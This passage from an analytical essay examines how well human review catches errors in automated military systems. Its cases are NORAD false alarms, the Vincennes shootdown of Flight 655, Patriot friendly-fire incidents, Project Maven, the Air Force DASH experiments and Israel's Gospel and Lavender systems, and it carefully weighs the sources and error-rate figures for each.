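They also had some luck, because the errors were crude. It is easier to doubt 220 missiles that have supposedly landed without any explosions than a single plausible track. There was also no acute confrontation with Moscow at the time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, warned that officials might have reacted more dangerously if tensions had been high or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, saw another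 weakness in plans to launch American missiles while an attack was still under way, because they left less time to confirm that the attack was real.

Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true if GAO meant premature alerts, not launches, although even an alert could have alarmed the Soviet Union.

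The repairs improved both the equipment and the way people checked its output. GAO reported that NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that programmers would stop running tests on the live system. NORAD also changed the format of its line-check messages and added a screen that showed what it was sending. At Strategic Air Command, the duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers and tankers upon any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

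This last change was useful because no repair could remove every false alarm. In March 1980, during a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system mistook a simulated target for a real one, and NORAD called a missile display conference, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

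On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners and Iranian fighters both used the airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship shot down the airliner, which had some 290 people on board.

The best account is *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty had tapes from the ship's Aegis system that recorded the airliner's position second by second and the buttons that operators pressed. The table gives times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

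| Time | What the data showed | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner took off and came onto the ship's radar at 47 miles | The crew began to track an unknown aircraft |
| 06:49–06:50 | It was climbing and sending the code that the airport tower had assigned | They sent radio warnings; an operator saw a military code and reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | It was 28 miles away and coming closer | The captain told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
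| 06:52 | It climbed through 10,000 feet and came within 20 miles | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | It was about 15 miles away and still climbing | A last warning went unanswered; an operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship | The captain had ordered them fired at five seconds past the minute |

The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes, and he was directing the gun battle for most of that time. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship heeled over as it turned sharply at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. One reviewer estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the decision.

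The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a coded signal with a coded reply. An operator briefly received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner had not sent it. The operator had aimed the device at the area around the airport and needed to change its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since weather conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The label "F-14" stayed with the airliner, although the code never appeared again.

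The altitude error came later and is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on information about aircraft, began to report that it was descending and speeding up. The petty officer's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

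Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are certain of what is happening reject data that contradict their belief and misperceive new data as confirming it. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and the ship was already in a battle. A fighter about to attack may well dive. The petty officer was sure the aircraft was a fighter and was shouting by the end.

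Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the aircraft's altitude on the console in front of him. He did not think to look at it before passing on the report of a descent, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." George Crist, the general who headed Central Command and reviewed Fogarty's findings, noted that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing.

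Three other crew members on the Vincennes also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had concluded this independently. They may have heard the same reports. Their agreement gave false reassurance, whereas disagreement between command posts had helped to expose an error in June 1980.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor did try to obtain independent confirmation by checking the published flight schedule, but found no airliner due. The schedule was the right kind of source, but it was hard to use because the control room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

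Much of the remaining evidence fit either a fighter or an airliner. An airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would also have taken off from that airfield and approached the ship, and it might also have ignored the radio warnings. Rogers delayed firing at 20 miles partly because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from a fighter. But he never received proof that the aircraft was civilian, so he treated it as hostile.

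The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude would not have been enough to save the airliner. The crew would also have needed positive evidence that it was civilian, or an order not to fire without better evidence of an attack.

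It is fair to call this a human error, since Aegis measured the altitude correctly and was not designed to identify aircraft types. But the display made the error easier to make, because the large screens the captain watched could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended that the Navy separate crucial data from the rest and consider showing on those screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

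The evidence for the climb is strong, because data from another ship, the USS Sides, and separate intelligence agreed with the tapes. The verdicts on blame deserve less confidence, because officers in the same armed forces reached them and Iran did not provide the flight recorder or wreckage. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn after Crowe objected.

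### What the Navy changed

Crist also proposed that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of complex ships and include overload in its battle simulations. The Navy pursued this idea in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which began in 1990. Researchers put naval teams through simulated air threats in which the identity and intentions of aircraft were ambiguous. They studied how the teams shared information and how displays could help them.

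The programme included a prototype display for commanders that plotted an aircraft's altitude over time and listed the evidence for and against its being hostile. Such a display would have shown Flight 655 as a rising line, so nobody would have had to compare the current altitude with earlier readings from memory. Listing the contrary evidence was meant to counter the tendency to notice only what fits the first explanation.

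The other part was training, in which crews practised under realistic stress, learned to volunteer relevant information and question doubtful reports, and reviewed their mistakes after each exercise. This addressed what happened between the petty officer and the adviser more directly than a faster computer would have. The main change was to treat sharing information within a crew as a skill that needs practice. However, the evidence came from simulators, and no series of real incidents shows how many mistaken attacks the training prevented.

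### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews faced the opposite problem, because this time the computer was wrong. Patriot's task was to defend against ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its software classified objects partly by how they flew.

The software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in March and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile in April. Patriot crews fired at both, and three airmen died. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the pilot believed was an enemy system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the pilot was reacting to a warning that the radar was tracking the aircraft.

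A British board of inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The system's criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the crew had received no reply when they queried the aircraft's transponder. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had too little practice in recognising false alarms.

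The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot as a whole. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged enemy missiles nine times in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each engagement.

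Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, involved friendly aircraft. The sample is so small that one fewer mistaken engagement would have made the share 10%, and one more would have made it 25%. If the engagements were independent and alike, the standard 95% range would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not independent or alike, so even that range is only a guide.

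The same two shootings amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would mean about one shooting per million observations, or fewer. As with Axelsson's computer alarms, the low base rate explains how so few errors per observation can make up such a large share of engagements.

The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, probably destroyed them all, and prevented any damage or loss of life from those missiles. A rule that made crews wait much longer before firing would have protected friendly aircraft but might have let a missile through.

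The board recommended more involvement by operators, but this would help only if they could get information that the software did not already have. In Iraq they often could not, because the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and links to other radars and command systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The board therefore also recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving batteries a better picture of the airspace. Each of these changes would give operators a reason to overrule a wrong classification.

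In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, put more weight on the role of people. He argued that the Army had automated the system's functions without thinking enough about what operators still had to do. Training relied too much on routine drills and gave crews too little of the expertise they needed to judge an unusual track, so they trusted the automation without examining it. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone has to approve each shot.

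This fits the British findings, but the investigations cannot establish whether operators trusted the software without question or had nothing else to go on. An operator who has one minute, no transponder reply and no contact with another radar may accept the software's label after careful thought. In laboratory studies of automation bias, researchers can distinguish the two by giving people contrary evidence and recording whether they use it.

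The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust their computer's altitude data over their colleagues' reports, while the Patriot crews would have done better to doubt their computer's classification. General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely. Operators needed to know which outputs were direct measurements, which were interpretations, and what other source they could check each one against.

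### Decisions that left no report

Investigators are good at establishing how a particular failure happened. Fogarty's team showed that the ship's computer held the correct altitude while the crew reported a false one. Witnesses alone could not have settled this, since they sincerely remembered a descent. The investigators of the missile warnings reproduced the June failure and traced the false numbers to one part of the system, but they could not reproduce the November failure. Brown also reported that the suspected chip would not fail again under test.

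It is harder to say how often such failures happen. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air-traffic centre near the Gulf in the week ending 13 July 1988, but Fogarty did not establish how many aircraft American crews had mistaken for a threat and then correctly identified. A crew that looked again and held fire would usually have had no reason to write a report. The investigators did learn of one earlier incident, which was on record because air-traffic controllers in Dubai had filed a formal protest. In June 1988, a British Airways pilot obeyed a warning from the USS Halyburton and turned into a near miss with another airliner.

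The count of Patriot engagements has the same gap. It includes friendly aircraft that crews fired at, but not those that the software misclassified and operators spared. Operators might have stopped eight such engagements, catching 80% of the software's ten errors, or they might have stopped none. In both cases, friendly aircraft would make up 18% of completed engagements.

The missile-warning record is better because officers logged thousands of conferences that ended without incident. But before June 1980, NORAD did not record false data from its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen could only estimate that such errors occurred two or three times a year.

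The record shows that officers could reject false attacks, but even a complete log could not show whether they would have recognised a real one. No Soviet attack took place, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray and erroneous data. Neither question can be answered from the events of 1979 and 1980, though realistic exercises that mix real and false warnings could provide some evidence.

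## Programme and exercise figures: Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, said in an interview republished by techyes that analysts sometimes got through as little as 4% of the video. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

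The public evidence on Maven consists mostly of numbers released by officials, contractors and researchers who worked with the Army. They cover staff, speed and strikes in some detail but barely cover errors. Nobody has published a second-by-second record of Maven at work like Fogarty's for the Vincennes.

### From a camera to an order

People use the name Maven for both the detection models and the Maven Smart System. The models, which several companies have supplied, are computer-vision programs that find and label objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where people see these labels and act on them. Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor after Google left the project in 2018 following employee protests. The difference matters for the figures below because a faster platform does not make the detections more accurate and can bring a wrong label to a commander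 sooner.

In the drone video, a detection model might label the truck with the tube under its tarpaulin, and an analyst would confirm or reject the label. The platform then shows the truck on a map together with radar data, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. If an officer selects the truck, the platform ranks the weapons that could hit it, and the officer picks one and sends the request up the chain of command. After the strike, analysts use the same screen to examine the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems for this work.

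Since late 2024, the platform has also included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Officers can ask them questions in ordinary English, or have them search and summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also generate lists of targets by type, rank the targets by importance, and get new lists within minutes of the damage reports. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that AI tools on the platform can support estimates of civilian harm.

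A summary is harder to check than a label on an image. An analyst can see the truck inside a yellow box, but an officer reading a summary of forty reports has to open the reports to find out whether the model left out the one that mentioned drilling.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers practise finding and identifying targets, ruling out unlawful ones and assigning the rest to firing units. They begin with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. In 2021, they searched satellite images of four East Coast states, according to ExecutiveGov (2021).

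Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, wrote that the corps had used the Smart System to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one.

Probasco works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The research team interviewed participants, watched an exercise in June 2023, and received data from the system from the corps. But the study is about how the Army developed the software. Probasco does not define "performance" or give a source for either headcount. The corps commander judged the project by targeting efficiency, so the comparison probably concerns how many targets each cell could handle in a given time.

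The claim has since become stronger. In 2026, CSET wrote that 20 people had accomplished what "had required" 2,000 in 2003. The earlier cell had 2,000 people, but it may not have needed them all, and some may have done work that the exercise did not call for. The figure of 20 may also leave out the company engineers whom Probasco's team saw working beside the soldiers during the exercises, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them.

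Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" to choose or dismiss a target in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That is plenty of time to dismiss a shed marked with a yellow box, but not to ask another agency about a doubtful truck.

Other claims concern only speed. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over the detection models in 2022, told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and that language models made it five times faster again. GZERO Media (2026) reports from an interview with Manson that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Together, these figures would imply about 100 a day before Maven. The two accounts may not be independent, since both came through Manson.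 Neither source defines "process", which could mean finding a possible target or completing every check on it.

### The strikes on Iran

Military fact sheets and statements give a count of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Defense One (2026). CSIS called this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Manson, in the interview republished by techyes, described it as nearly double the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless CSIS was using a baseline other than the 2003 attack.

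The pace then fell, settling at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. CENTCOM's totals show a further decline. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and the 6 April edition counts more than 13,000 in total. That is about 460 a day in the first period and 280 a day over the next 25 days.

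Staff had prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, and American forces worked from a list that Central Command had long maintained. According to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. The first-day total is therefore weak evidence of how fast anyone can check a new target.

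CSIS attributes the later slowdown partly to aircraft needing maintenance, crews needing rest, and commanders probably saving expensive missiles. It also thinks the original target list was running out and new targets took time to identify, confirm and develop into a plan of attack. If so, "processing" 5,000 targets a day cannot mean making 5,000 targets ready to strike, because a command that could do that would not have run short of targets. Some of the slow work evidently remained, possibly including the most important checks.

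Officials nevertheless treat the strike total as a measure of the software's success. In September 2026, Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called this "using AI at scale" (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By then, the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January. But Maven might have "helped" either by finding an unknown target or by showing a known one on a map. The strike would depend on a machine's detection only in the first case.

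### How accurate are the detections?

Critics often cite a test in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. These figures come from Manson's article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 28 February 2024). They are nearly three years old, and they describe the detection models before anyone reviewed the labels.

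Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher figure. In December 2017, a week after Maven's first combat trials began, its software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The difference does not show that the models got worse, because the 2017 figure was for video from one kind of small drone, and the later test may have used harder images or finer categories.

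Officials do not appear to have published a newer figure for accuracy. According to *The Maven Program*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, the director of the geospatial agency reported in 2025 that the number of users had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and that the models' response time had improved by 80%. During the Iran war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance for *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). The models have very probably improved since 2024, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

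Even a new percentage would not show how many of the flagged vehicles are launchers unless it came with a false-alarm rate. Suppose the published accuracy of 60% is the hit rate and one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, as in the theory section's example. If the model also flags 1% of the other vehicles, 6% of the candidates would be launchers. If it flags only 0.01% of them, the share would be 86%.

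The 60% figure also looks less damning given how much video used to go unwatched. If analysts watch 4% of the video and recognise 84% of the launchers in it, they find about 3% of all launchers. If a model scans all the video and flags 60% of the launchers, and analysts confirm 84% of those, they find about 50%. This is a strong argument for using the software to search, but not for trusting its labels. The extra coverage does not help someone who lives near a wrongly labelled truck.

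Probasco gives some evidence that soldiers did notice when the models were wrong. In one case, they saw performance fall as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. They could do so because they could see the image and still had the skill Bainbridge feared people would lose.

### Does the speed cost rigour?

CSIS claims that the Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can direct the system and confirm the labels. But confirming labels protects quality only if the people doing it have enough time and information, and whether they do has to be tested separately.

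The best argument for the claim is that targeting staff used to waste most of their time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that staff had spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. Colonel Molly Solsbury of Central Command described a similar gain to Defense One (2023), saying that AI was saving time on chores such as copying, pasting and making sure that an email reached the right people, not on sorting through video for targets. More people could then look at an operation, and if one piece of information contradicted another, everybody knew where it came from and where to discuss it. The optimistic prediction in the theory section depends on automation working this way.

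The reported reduction from 2,000 people to 20 for the same output cuts staff time per target a hundredfold. If staff used to spend 100 hours on a target, 3 of them on analysis by Cukor's percentages, they now have one hour in total. Even if the software does all the gathering and they spend the whole hour on analysis, that is a third of the time they spent on analysis before.

| Staff time per target falls by a factor of | Analysis time if it takes up all the remaining time | Analysis time if it takes up half |
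|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 times as much as before | 1.7 times as much |
| 33 | About the same | Half |
| 50 | Two thirds | One third |
| 100 | One third | One sixth |

A tenfold saving could therefore leave room for much more analysis, so CSIS may be right about moderate gains. If the saving exceeds a factor of about 33, people necessarily have less time to think about each target.

This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different settings. Cukor was talking loosely about military intelligence before Maven, while the hundredfold saving compares an exercise with a war. The result also depends heavily on Cukor's 3%. If the true share was 1%, a hundredfold saving would leave analysis time unchanged, and if it was 10%, only a tenth of that time would remain. Less time need not mean worse analysis, since an analyst who sees all the sources on one map may find in a minute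 a contradiction that used to take an hour.

Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. One soldier's habit shows that the confirmation step on which CSIS relies can amount to no more than a click, though not how common this is. Manson's book deserves some weight here because its account is not hostile. Manson spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year, according to Tech Policy Press.

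### Software that proposes plans

The US Air Force has published more about how often its software was wrong. In 2025, it ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these, software proposed options to battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Breaking Defense reported that in the first experiment, software helped a staff decide seven times as fast and produce three times as many valid solutions.

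The second experiment was about choosing a weapon for a target already identified. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools for them. The organisers then compared crews with and without the tools. Software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

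Henley also writes that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, was more cautious, saying the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

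At a validity of 70%, about 90 of the 300 options for an average problem would be unusable, and an option picked at random would fail 30% of the time. A commander needs only one good plan and doesn't have to read all 300, but somebody has to choose the few that the commander sees. If the software makes that choice too, people have to check its ranking.

In the third experiment, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to work out full courses of action, such as how to protect a drifting Navy ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. They took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The best AI tool was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its options were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

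This is good evidence that software can plan well, but the comparison favoured the machine. It set the best of several tools against typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training. Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that they covered only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

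In particular, the simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97% figure may therefore be weak evidence about the kind of mistake that Claude described from the second experiment.

Neither the second nor the third experiment tested vetting. In the second, the crews started with an identified target, so a perfect score would mean they had chosen the right weapon for the truck, whether the truck was a launcher or a drilling rig. In the third, 97% was the share of plans that were good before anyone reviewed them. The Air Force did not report how many of the bad plans its officers would have caught.

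### The error rate after review

The figures on Maven all omit how often reviewers approve wrong targets. Two commands could each have 20 targeting staff, use the same detection model and strike 400 targets a day. If reviewers in one caught every wrong candidate, while 5% of the targets approved in the other were wrong, the second would carry out 20 wrongful strikes a day. Both would still report the same staffing, speed, detection accuracy and number of strikes.

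The White House claimed in April 2026 that all of the more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign were legitimate military ones, according to Klare. That cannot be right if the school in Minab is among them. An error rate of 1% would have meant about 130 wrong targets. To estimate the real rate, investigators would have to draw a random sample of the strikes and establish from independent evidence what was at each site. By the rule from the theory section, they would need to check about 300 strikes and find no errors to be confident that the rate was below 1%.

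Detection accuracy is no substitute, because a strike can be wrong even when the detection is correct. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes this from Manson's book and adds the account of a survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside it.

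Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced there in December 2017. This counts against the claim that AI had already made targeting more humane, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the software contributed to, and other parts of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

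The error rate would be easier to measure in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers of an exercise like Scarlet Dragon know what their practice targets are. They could add decoys, out-of-date files and civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, then count how many of these the reviewers approve at 50 candidates an hour and at 1,000. The corps was still running the exercise in December 2025 (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*), so it could do this with the current software and the soldiers who use it.

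## Testimony and leaked documents: Gaza and the drone campaigns

Unnamed intelligence officers said that reviewers in the Israeli campaign in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each candidate target, and that about 10% of the candidates were wrong. The Israeli military disputes the officers' account of how it chose targets. There are no comparable public figures for Maven.

The war began after Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed around 1,200 people. Within six months, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call had described two systems that helped the military find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

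### The Gospel and the supply of targets

In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on conversations with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel works through more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. A former officer said a person looks at each target before the attack but need not spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. The military set up the division, a unit of several hundred soldiers, in 2019 to produce targets with AI.

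The best-known figure about the Gospel came from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, rather than from these sources. He told the Israeli news site Ynet on the record that the division's "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day in May 2021, and that the military had at times created 50 a year in Gaza in the past. The first rate is 730 times the second, but the second probably describes quiet years or one kind of target, because 50 new targets a year could not have supplied the thousands that Israel struck in 2008 and 2014. Strike counts that +972 Magazine took from several sources show a smaller rise.

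| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier campaigns. The more important change may be that the supply of targets lasted. Intelligence sources said the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014.

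Software did not produce all of these targets. The military counted 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets in 2023 as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier campaigns said that they could link some floor of nearly every tower to Hamas, and that the link served as a reason to bring down the whole building. In such a case the information in the file may be correct, so vetting would not stop the strike, and the doubtful step is validation.

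### Lavender and the 20-second check

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to produce human targets. They described a system that learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of evidence such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

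Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 paper on Lavender, calls its method positive-unlabelled learning in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The software learns from a few confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians. It scores people by how closely they resemble the militants, and someone must choose the score above which a person becomes a candidate.

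According to the officers, a name above that threshold went through several more steps. An officer checked that the person was a man, on the reasoning that Hamas's military wing has no women. Other software linked the man to a family home, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when he seemed to have entered it. Staff then estimated how many civilians a strike would kill and chose a bomb. The 20 seconds cover only the check that the person was a man, not all the human time spent on a strike.

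The main claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Sources among the six officers |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four; one of them, the senior officer B., described this as a peak that moved with the threshold |
| A manual check of several hundred names found 90% accuracy | More than one, including B. |
| The only required check was that the target was male | More than one, including B. |
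| The check took about 20 seconds | B., describing B.'s own work |
| The military accepted a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two, who gave limits of 15 and 20 |

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so twenty officers working ten hours a day could finish them in just over a day. If each review took an hour, the same officers would need about six months.

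A later report, The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), also describes a 20-second decision review, for "time constrained targets", but it may not be separate evidence. It says that the military routinely ran its systems with confidence as low as 80%. B. was talking about names on a list, not targets that may soon disappear. The 80% figure is also the software's own estimate, whereas the 90% came from people checking its results.

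### How many of the names were wrong?

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, similarly concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But the 10% comes from one sample taken about two weeks into the war. If the sample held 300 names and 30 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 names, accounting only for random sampling error.

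The meaning of "wrong" matters more, and the article is inconsistent about it. Abraham reports that the sample measured whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he treats the wrong 10% as people who were not in the military wing at all. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as correct by the first standard and wrong by the second. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, labelled as Hamas operatives.

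There are other reasons to think the figure is too low. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold, after which the machine began to propose police and civil defence workers. Presumably more of these added names were wrong than of those in the sample. The analysts who checked the sample may also have used the same intelligence as the software, and so missed any errors in it. A correct name could still lead to the wrong man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

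The figure could also be too high. The analysts may have counted names as errors only because they found too little evidence. The threshold may at times have been higher than when they drew the sample. The check on sex would have removed any women from the list, although there may have been few if the software had learned mostly from men.

If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, Lavender's list included about 33,300 militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had roughly 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Lavender was also used to identify members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, which may account for the difference. Even so, the list would have had to include nearly every militant in Gaza. More likely, the list was less accurate at its peak than in the sample, or the military was using a broader definition of a militant.

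### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. According to the IDF, its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Commanders then had to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. The IDF also said that a lawful target includes any member of an organised armed group, which would cover junior militants, and that the clear majority of munitions were precision-guided.

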